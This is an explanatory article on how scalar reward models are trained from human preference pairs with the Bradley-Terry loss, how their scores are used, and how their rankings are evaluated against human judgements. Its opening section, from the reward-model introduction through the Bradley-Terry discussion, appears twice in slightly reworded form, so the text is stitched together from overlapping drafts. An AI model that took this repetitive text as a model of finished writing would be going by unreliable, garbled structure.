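# Scalar reward models trained on open preference data, and how well their rankings match human judgements

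## How choices between two answers become a score for each

A reward model is a language model altered to return a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and one answer, and gives that answer a score. A higher score means that people would be more likely to prefer the answer. Developers train reward models on records of people's choices between answers. They then use the scores to pick out good answers, or to train another language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI companies keep most records of these choices private, so much of what outsiders know comes from open collections. Two of the most widely used are the comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022 and the Stanford Human Preferences set, which comes from Reddit.

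In their first and longest stage of training, language models learn to predict the next word of existing text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for "helpful" that a computer could maximise, but people can recognise a helpful answer. A reward model is an attempt to turn that recognition into something a computer can calculate.

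### Comparing instead of grading

Grading a chatbot's answer requires a scale, and readers don't have one in mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. Statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) recommended comparisons for experiments with no natural measuring scale. Bradley came to the subject through taste tests, where a judge's palate tires and it helps to present only a couple of samples at a time.

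A second reason is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as the intuition for why preference data works so well. OpenAI researchers also asked for comparisons rather than ratings when training models to summarise Reddit posts (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*).

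Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt may be a single question or a whole conversation up to that point. The label may be cruder than the annotator's actual judgement. In Anthropic's early work, according to Lambert, annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which side of the middle they had picked.

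"Chosen" means only that an answer was preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong. Where the rejected answers come from therefore matters a good deal. Zhao warns that if they are all obviously bad, the model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusals and nothing subtle about truthfulness. If the two answers are nearly the same, the labels get noisy.

### From text to one number

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that encodes the token in its context. To write text, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a large matrix, which yields one value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values determine the next token.

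To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that matrix with a single linear layer, called the scalar head. The layer multiplies each entry of the last hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give one number for the whole answer. The prompt and the answer go in together as one text, because the quality of an answer depends on the prompt. The score comes from the last token because in GPT-type models a token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last token's state can reflect the entire answer. Software processes texts in batches and pads the short ones to equal length, so programmers must apply the head to the last real token rather than to the padding. *Reward Modeling* (2025), a programming tutorial, singles this out as the key detail.

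Stiennon and colleagues attached a randomly initialised head to a model that already wrote decent summaries. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. The design has barely changed since. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA added a linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters. They trained it on 82,000 preference pairs and found that one pass through the data worked best.

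### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Nothing so far ties the number to anyone's preferences. The tie is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Give every item a positive worth π. Then

P(i preferred to j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An item of worth 3 wins against an item of worth 1 three times in four. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with getting there first, in 1929, with chess players in mind, and Elo ratings in chess have the same form. Reward models use the logarithm of the worth as the score r. With π = exp(r), the formula becomes

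P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and m is the score margin, the difference between the two scores. A margin of zero gives a probability of one half.

Training runs the formula backwards. The labels are known and the scores are not, so the training program adjusts the network until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a prompt x, the loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice:

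loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Stiennon and colleagues used this loss in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues took it over for InstructGPT.

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the same prompt at 2.1, 1.3 and −0.4. Each pair of scores implies a probability that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other, and a loss that depends on which answer the annotator chose.

| Pair | Margin | Probability that people prefer the higher-scored answer | Loss if they do | Loss if they don't |
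|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Second and third | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.87 |
| First and third | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.58 |

Training on a pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The size of the push, given by the slope of the loss, is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. For the first pair, it is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 0.69 if not. For the third pair, it is 0.08 or 0.92. The model therefore changes very little when a label agrees with a wide margin between the scores, and much more when a label contradicts one. The push from a surprising label is equally strong whether the label corrects the model or is the annotator's mistake.

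InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this. It also took less computation, because the network needs only nine runs to score the answers in all 36 pairs.

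### Scores have no zero

Adding 5 to every score in the example gives 7.1, 6.3 and 4.6. The margins are still 0.8, 1.7 and 2.5, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. The 1952 version has the same property under multiplication. Doubling every worth π leaves the fractions unchanged, so Bradley and Terry had to require that the worths sum to one to give each a definite value.

For reward models, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt and the constant cancels. Zhao proves this by replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), for any function c of the prompt, which leaves every difference within a prompt unchanged. A score of 2.1 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to a different prompt that scored 1.3. Comparing the two scores may still be informative, but the training data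 contains no preference pairs made up of answers to different prompts.

Developers usually fix the overall level of the scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang's team did the same with answers written by annotators. This sets one constant for the whole model but leaves a separate constant for each prompt undetermined.

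### Ranking candidates, and what the ranking is for

The reward model can then rank candidate answers to a prompt by scoring each one and sorting them by score. Since no score depends on the other candidates, ranking n answers takes n scorings.

Best-of-n is the most direct use of a reward model. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, but the language model has to write n answers for every one delivered. The scores have no fixed zero point, which doesn't matter here because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

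It can do harm in data filtering, where developers use the scores to decide which examples are worth training on. Keeping the best answer to each prompt is safe. Throwing out everything below one cutoff, across all prompts, compares scores that the training never made comparable. Averages over a fixed set of prompts are safe again, because the same offsets enter every average, and Ouyang and colleagues used them freely. They picked their supervised model by its reward score on held-out prompts. Two of the authors, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, also spent an hour each looking for the best introductory text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, and the highest reward score decided the contest. (Almeida won.)

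The third use is reinforcement learning. The language model under training, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A diagram in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the reward model in place of the game or simulator that would normally supply the points, except that developers have to train the reward model on data from people. OpenAI's two projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy from producing text too different from the reward model's training data.

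Wang and colleagues dropped that penalty and used a different algorithm, which has the policy write eight answers to each prompt and then subtracts the group's average score from each. In the three-answer example the average is 1.0, leaving 1.1, 0.3 and −1.4, and adding 5 to every score beforehand would not change these results. The lack of a fixed scale still caused a problem when they wanted to penalise answers that slipped into another language in reply to an English prompt. Because the scores were unbounded, they could not say in advance what number would count as very bad, so they gave such answers a score ten points below the lowest in the current batch.

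### Other ways to judge answers

A pairwise model takes in a prompt and two answers and outputs a preference between them. Unlike a scalar model, it can compare the answers directly. Ranking n answers by comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, whereas a scalar model needs only n scorings. The counts are equal for three answers, but 16 answers need 120 comparisons and 500 need 124,750. A knockout tournament can find a winner in n − 1 comparisons, but such shortcuts rely on the preferences being consistent with one another, which a pairwise model does not guarantee.

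A generative judge keeps the language model's ability to write and uses it to state a verdict. It can compare two answers or grade one. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model grades several of its own answers to a prompt from 0 to 5, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair for its next round of training. A generative judge must generate text for each verdict, whereas a scalar head needs one pass over the answer.

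Some scalar models learn from people's ratings rather than from comparisons, using regression. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes regression and Bradley-Terry as the two popular approaches.

### What Bradley-Terry takes for granted

The formula places all answers to a prompt on a single scale and assumes that everyone's choices depend on it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, and each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever answer seems better to them. Disagreement between people is therefore treated as noise around a shared value. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If they follow a normal distribution,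 the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice.

A single set of worths for all judges can hide disagreement between them. In one example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets, and each diet appeared in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge preferred it in seven. When the results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and the test found no significant difference between them. The large effect was the disagreement between the judges. A reward model trained on everyone's labels together can hide disagreement in the same way.

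The formula also cannot represent cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, and when the three preferences are equally strong, the model fits them best by giving all three answers the same score. Even without a cycle, the odds for two of the pairs determine the odds for the third. In the worked example, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 for the first answer over the second and 5.5 to 1 for the second over the third. The odds for the first over the third must then be the product, about 12 to 1, even if people's actual preferences differ.

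One can check the formula against data when judges compare the same few items many times. Bradley did so for a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product and found no reason to doubt the formula. He wrote that it usually fitted his food and consumer data well. In preference data for language models, however, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues stress, so there is no observed frequency for a given pair to test the formula against.

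The classical method needs a connected design, in which every group of items has at least one comparison with the items outside it, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley-Terry model*. Preference data doesn't meet this condition, because answers to different prompts aren't compared with each other. The method can still work because a single network produces all the scores. It uses the same weights for every answer, so what it learns from one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network of this kind recovers the true values up to an additive constant.

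They also argue that Bradley-Terry isn't necessary. Picking the best answer from a set only requires putting the answers in the right order, and any score that rises with the true value will do that. Bradley-Terry is meant to produce probabilities that match how often people choose each answer, which is a harder problem. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and learns to predict whether it won or lost its comparison. The prediction is then used as the score.

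Across more than 12,000 training runs, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry. The runs used prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and the test was best-of-500 sampling. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than a tenth of the labels were wrong. I would not rely too heavily on this result.

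## How choices between two answers become a score for each

A reward model is a language model modified to output a score instead of text. It takes a prompt and one answer, and a higher score means that people would be more likely to prefer that answer. Developers train reward models on records of people's choices between answers. They then use the scores to select good answers or to train another language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI companies keep most of these records private, so much of what outsiders know comes from open datasets. Two widely used ones are the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit.

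Language models spend the first and longest stage of their training predicting the next word of existing text, such as web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody has a formula for "helpful" that a computer could maximise, but people can recognise a helpful answer. A reward model is an attempt to turn that recognition into something a computer can calculate.

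### Comparing instead of grading

Grading a chatbot's answer requires a scale, and readers don't have one ready. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. Statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) recommended comparisons for experiments with no natural measuring scale. Bradley had come to the subject through taste tests, where it helps to present only a few samples at a time because a judge's palate tires.

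Judging answers is also far easier than writing them, and people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI likewise collected comparisons rather than ratings to train their reward model for summaries of Reddit posts.

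Each comparison produces a preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt may be a single question or a whole conversation. The label leaves out how strongly the annotator may have preferred the chosen answer. In Anthropic's early work, according to Lambert, annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which side of the middle they had picked.

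A "chosen" answer is one judged better than the alternative, though both may be wrong. What the model learns therefore depends partly on where the rejected answers come from. Zhao warns that if they are all obviously bad, the model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusals and nothing subtle about truthfulness. If the two answers are nearly the same, the labels become noisy.

### From text to one number

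A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The final layer produces a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that encodes the token in its context. To write text, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a large matrix. This yields one value for every token in the vocabulary, and those values determine which token comes next.

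To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that matrix with a single linear layer, called the scalar head. It multiplies each entry of the last hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give one score for the whole answer. The model reads the prompt and the answer as one text, because the quality of an answer depends on what was asked. The score comes from the last token because, in GPT-type models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's state can reflect the entire answer. Software processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones to equal length, so programmers must apply the head to the last real token rather than to the padding. *Reward Modeling* (2025), a programming tutorial, describes this as the key detail.

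Stiennon and colleagues initialised their head with random weights and attached it to a model that already wrote decent summaries. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. The design has barely changed since. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA put a linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters. They trained it on 82,000 preference pairs and found that one pass through the data worked best.

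### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Nothing so far ties the number to anyone's preferences. The tie is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Give every item a positive worth π. Then

P(i preferred to j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An item of worth 3 wins against an item of worth 1 three times in four. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with getting there first, in 1929, with chess players in mind, and Elo ratings in chess have the same form. Reward models use the logarithm of the worth as the score r. With π = exp(r), the formula becomes

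P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and m is the score margin, the difference between the two scores. A margin of zero gives a probability of one half.

Training runs the formula backwards. The training program has the labels and needs the scores, so it adjusts the network until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a prompt x, the loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice:

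loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Stiennon and colleagues used this loss in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues took it over for InstructGPT.

Suppose a reward model gives three answers to the same prompt the scores 2.1, 1.3 and −0.4. For each pair of answers, the scores imply a probability that one is preferred to the other, and a loss that depends on which one the annotator chose.

| Pair | Margin | Probability that people prefer the higher-scored answer | Loss if they do | Loss if they don't |
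|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Second and third | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.87 |
| First and third | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.58 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. Its size is one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. For the first and second answers, that is 0.31 if the annotator agreed with the scores and 0.69 if not. For the first and third, it is 0.08 or 0.92. Pairs that the model already orders by a wide margin, in agreement with the annotator, therefore change it very little, while labels it considered unlikely change it much more. The loss is the same whether an unlikely label is a valuable correction or a misclick.

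InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this. It also took less computation, because the network ran once per answer rather than separately for each pair.

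### Scores have no zero

Adding 5 to every score in the example raises the scores to 7.1, 6.3 and 4.6 but leaves the margins at 0.8, 1.7 and 2.5, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. In the 1952 version, the equivalent change is multiplication. Doubling every worth π leaves the fractions the same, so Bradley and Terry had to require that the worths sum to one to give them definite values.

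In a reward model, the amount added to every score can also vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt and the amount cancels. Zhao's one-line proof replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt, which leaves every difference within a prompt unchanged. A score of 2.1 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to another question that scored 1.3. The two scores may still be informative, but the training data contains no preference pairs that compare answers to different prompts.

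Developers usually fix the overall level of the scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with annotator-written answers. This sets one constant for the whole model but not a separate one for each prompt.

### Ranking candidates, and what the ranking is for

Candidate answers to a prompt can then be ranked by scoring each one and sorting by score. Since no score depends on the other candidates, ranking n answers takes n scorings.

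The most direct use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, but the language model must write n answers for every one delivered. The scores have no fixed zero point, which doesn't matter here because they are only compared between answers to the same prompt.

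It can do harm in data filtering, where developers use the scores to decide which examples are worth training on. Keeping the best answer to each prompt is safe. Throwing out everything below one cutoff, across all prompts, compares scores that the training never made comparable. Averages over a fixed set of prompts are safe again, because the same offsets enter every average, and Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores freely in this way. They picked their supervised model by its score on held-out prompts. Two of the authors, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, also spent an hour each looking for the best introductory text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, and the highest reward score decided the contest. (Almeida won.)

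In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A diagram in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the reward model replacing the game or simulator that would normally provide the score, but developers have to train the reward model on human judgements. OpenAI's two projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy from producing text too different from the reward model's training data.

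Wang and colleagues dropped that penalty and used a different algorithm. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then rescales by the spread. In the three-answer example the average is 1.0, which leaves 1.1, 0.3 and −1.4 before rescaling. Adding 5 to every original score would not change these figures. The lack of a fixed scale still made it hard to penalise answers that slipped into another language in reply to an English prompt, because no score could be known in advance to be very bad. They gave such answers a score ten below the lowest in the current batch.

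### Other ways to judge answers

A pairwise model takes in a prompt and two answers together and returns a verdict on the pair. This lets it compare the answers directly, which a scalar model never does. However, ranking n answers by comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, while a scalar model needs only n scorings. Three answers need three of either, but 16 answers need 120 comparisons and 500 need 124,750. A knockout tournament can find a winner in n − 1 comparisons, but such shortcuts rely on the verdicts being consistent with one another, which a pairwise model doesn't guarantee.

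A generative judge keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its verdict as text. It can compare two answers or grade one. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model grades several of its own answers to a prompt from 0 to 5, and the highest- and lowest-graded answers form a preference pair for its next round of training. A generative judge has to produce text for every verdict, whereas a scalar head needs one pass over the answer.

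Some scalar models learn by regression on people's ratings instead of from comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes regression and Bradley-Terry as the two popular approaches.

### What Bradley-Terry takes for granted

The formula places all answers to a prompt on a single scale and derives everyone's choices from it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever answer seems better to them. If the differences between biases have a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. (If they follow a bell curve instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Bradley reports that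 the two models give very similar results in practice.) Under these assumptions, disagreement between people is noise around a shared value.

Fitting one set of worths to several judges can hide disagreement between them. In one example from the 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets, with ten comparisons per diet for each judge. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge preferred it in seven. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, a spread well within chance. The large effect was the disagreement between the judges, which the pooled results don't show. A reward model trained on everyone's labels together can hide disagreement in the same way.

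The formula also rules out cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, and when the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Even without a cycle, the odds for two of the pairs determine the odds for the third. In the worked example, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 for the first answer over the second and 5.5 to 1 for the second over the third. The odds for the first over the third must then be the product, about 12 to 1, even if people's actual preferences differ.

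With enough data, one can check whether the Bradley-Terry model fits. Bradley did this for a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product and found no reason to doubt the model. He wrote that it usually fitted his food and consumer data well. His judges compared the same few items repeatedly, but in preference data for language models an answer typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues stress. There is therefore no observed frequency for a given pair to compare with the model's prediction.

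The classical method also needs a "connected design", described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley-Terry model*, in which every group of items has at least one comparison with an item outside it. Preference data lacks this, because answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt. The method still works because a single network with the same weights produces all the scores, so training on one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network of this kind recovers the true values up to an additive constant.

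They also argue that developers don't need Bradley-Terry. Picking the best answer from a set only requires the right order, and any score that rises whenever the true value rises will provide it. Bradley-Terry is also meant to produce probabilities that match how often people choose each answer, which may be harder. They propose using an ordinary classifier instead. It takes one answer at a time and learns to predict whether that answer won or lost its comparison, and the prediction serves as the score.

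Across more than 12,000 training runs, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry on a best-of-500 test, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than a tenth of the labels were wrong. The prompts came mainly from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The labels came from an existing reward model rather than from people, with artificial errors added, so all the preferences reflected a single scale. The models tested were small classifiers and networks working on fixed numerical summaries of the text, which differ greatly from a 72-billion-parameter model with a scalar head.

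In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. In principle, these comparisons would also supply the offsets between prompts' scores, which comparisons within a single prompt leave undetermined. But the simulated annotator only had to compare two numbers, so the experiments don't show whether a person could judge if a recipe is a better answer than a proof.

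The order of the scores is enough for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model also depends on the size of the margins. Zhao proves that the ideal policy with this penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the probability of the answer that scored 2.1, relative to the one that scored 1.3, rises by a factor of 2.2. Doubling all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but raises that factor to 5.

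## Measuring how closely a ranking matches human judgements

Researchers test a reward model on human judgements that were not used to train it, usually a held-out split of the preference data. They can summarise the results as a single number in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models scores better.

Suppose people rank five answers to a prompt from best to worst as A, B, C, D, E. Model 1's scores rank them B, A, C, E, D, and Model 2's scores rank them A, B, E, D, C.

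| Measure | What it is | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in the right order | 80% | 70% |
| Kendall's tau | Share of pairs in the right order minus share in the wrong order | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spearman correlation | Closeness of the two sets of ranks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Top-1 accuracy | Whether the highest-scored answer is people's favourite | No | Yes |
| Reciprocal rank | One divided by people's rank for the highest-scored answer | 0.5 | 1 |
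| NDCG | Quality of the whole list, with early places weighted more | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| ROC AUC, if A, B and C are good and D and E bad | Share of good-bad pairs in the right order | 1 | 0.67 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better), if neighbouring scores are 1 apart | Gap between implied probabilities and results | 0.14 | 0.17 |

### Pairs in the right order

Pairwise accuracy is the most common measure. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, counts a pair as correct when the model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, so random guessing gets 50% on average. The same measure can be applied to longer rankings. For example, if people rank five answers from A (best) to E (worst), there are ten pairs to compare. Model 1 swaps A with B and D with E, so it gets eight pairs right, or 80%. Model 2 reverses the order of C, D and E, which makes three pairs wrong and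 lowers its accuracy to 70%.

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. With c pairs right and w wrong out of N,

tau = (c − w) / N

If there are no ties, w = N − c, and so

tau = (2c − N) / N = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 72% is therefore equivalent to a tau of 0.44, although 0.44 looks much less impressive.

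Spearman correlation works on ranks instead of pairs. With n answers, and d the difference between an answer's two ranks,

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Model 1 puts four answers one place out, so Σd² is 4. Model 2 puts C and E two places out, so Σd² is 8. Because the differences are squared, one badly misplaced answer lowers the Spearman correlation more than several small errors do. The order B, C, D, A, E has three wrong pairs and a tau of 0.4, the same as Model 2's, but its Spearman correlation is 0.4 instead of Model 2's 0.6 because A falls from first to fourth.

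Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau use only the order of the items. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, so it is sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a Google study of machine translation, gives an example where adding one extreme point produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, compared with a tau of 0.82.

Accuracy, tau and Spearman share a blind spot: swapping the best two answers costs exactly as much as swapping the worst two.

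### The top of the ranking

Best-of-5 sampling delivers only the highest-scored answer, which is B under Model 1 and A under Model 2. The less accurate model is the better one for this purpose. How much better depends on the number of candidates. If someone draws n of the five answers at random, each model picks the best of those drawn this often:

| Answers drawn | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
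| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

The first row is pairwise accuracy. With more candidates, A and B are more often drawn together, and Model 1 then picks the wrong one. Model 2's mistakes among C, D and E affect its pick only when neither A nor B is drawn.

Top-1 accuracy measures how often a model ranks the right answer first. Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. These scores are not comparable with pairwise ones. A model that ranks the right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time on average could have a top-1 accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether its errors fall on different prompts or the same ones. A lower score on a top-1 test than on a pairwise test therefore doesn't by itself mean that the questions are harder.

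Top-1 accuracy treats every wrong pick alike, although delivering B is a much smaller failure than delivering E. Mean reciprocal rank scores a pick of B as 1/2 and a pick of E as 1/5, then averages the scores over prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) calculates it from the rank people give the model's top answer, as in the table. The version common in search research uses the rank the model gives people's top answer. If the model ranks the answers B, C, D, A, E, the first version gives 1/2 and the second gives 1/4. The first suits best-of-n better because users see only the model's top answer.

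NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, also comes from search engines. In this example, answers A to E are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. NDCG divides each answer's points by log₂(place + 1), where place is its position in the model's ranking, and adds up the results. Model 1 gets 6.91, Model 2 gets 7.10, and the perfect order gets 7.32. Dividing by the perfect total gives 0.94 for Model 1 and 0.97 for Model 2. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a random order averages 0.81 and an exact reversal still gets 0.61. They also depend on how many points someone chooses to give each answer.

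When a prompt has only two answers, as in much preference data, these measures give no information beyond accuracy. Tau and Spearman are both 1 if the model ranks the two answers correctly and −1 if it doesn't, and mean reciprocal rank is halfway between the accuracy and 1.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A program can check the answers to some questions, which labels each answer right or wrong but doesn't rank them. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being the value expected by chance.

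AUC depends heavily on which replies count as right. If only A is right, Model 1 scores 0.75 and Model 2 scores 1. If A and B are right, both score 1. If A, B and C are right, Model 1 scores 1 and Model 2 scores 0.67. The order among the right replies never affects AUC, so AUC doesn't help find the best of several acceptable replies.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 answers per prompt from the same language model and checked automatically whether each was correct. Before calculating AUC, they rescaled the scores within each prompt so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. This removes each prompt's arbitrary constant, but it also gives the highest-scored answer a 1 whether 4 or 28 of the 32 answers were correct, so some of the errors in the combined AUC come from the rescaling. Their best-of-K curves avoid this problem by showing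 how often the highest-scored answer is correct as the number of candidates K rises from 1 to 32, a real-data version of the small table above.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely the probabilities implied by a model's score margins match how often the model ranks pairs correctly. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers sort pairs into bins by margin and find the gap in each bin between the average implied probability and the share of pairs ranked correctly. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

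Suppose Model 1 gives B, A, C, E and D the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Four pairs have a margin of 1, which implies a probability of 0.73, but only two of them are in the right order, a gap of 0.23. The three pairs with a margin of 2 are all right, against an implied 0.88. The remaining three are also right, with implied probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98. The weighted average of the gaps is 0.14. (Ten pairs are far too few for a real test, since each bin needs enough pairs for a stable frequency.)

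Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the error to 0.20 without changing the ranking. A model that gave every answer the same score would imply a 50% chance for either answer in every pair. It would be perfectly calibrated if the chosen answer were equally likely to come first or second, but useless for choosing between answers. Calibration is therefore worth reporting alongside a measure of order, but can't replace one. Wen and colleagues found that calibration predicted results after optimisation much less well than the measures of order did.

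### What translation researchers had already learned

Long before reward models, researchers built programs to score machine translations and summaries, and had to check whether the scores agreed with people's. They call these programs metrics and the testing meta-evaluation. Annual shared tasks have compared translation metrics with human judgements. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that a reward model does the same job as a metric and that researchers in the two fields barely communicate.

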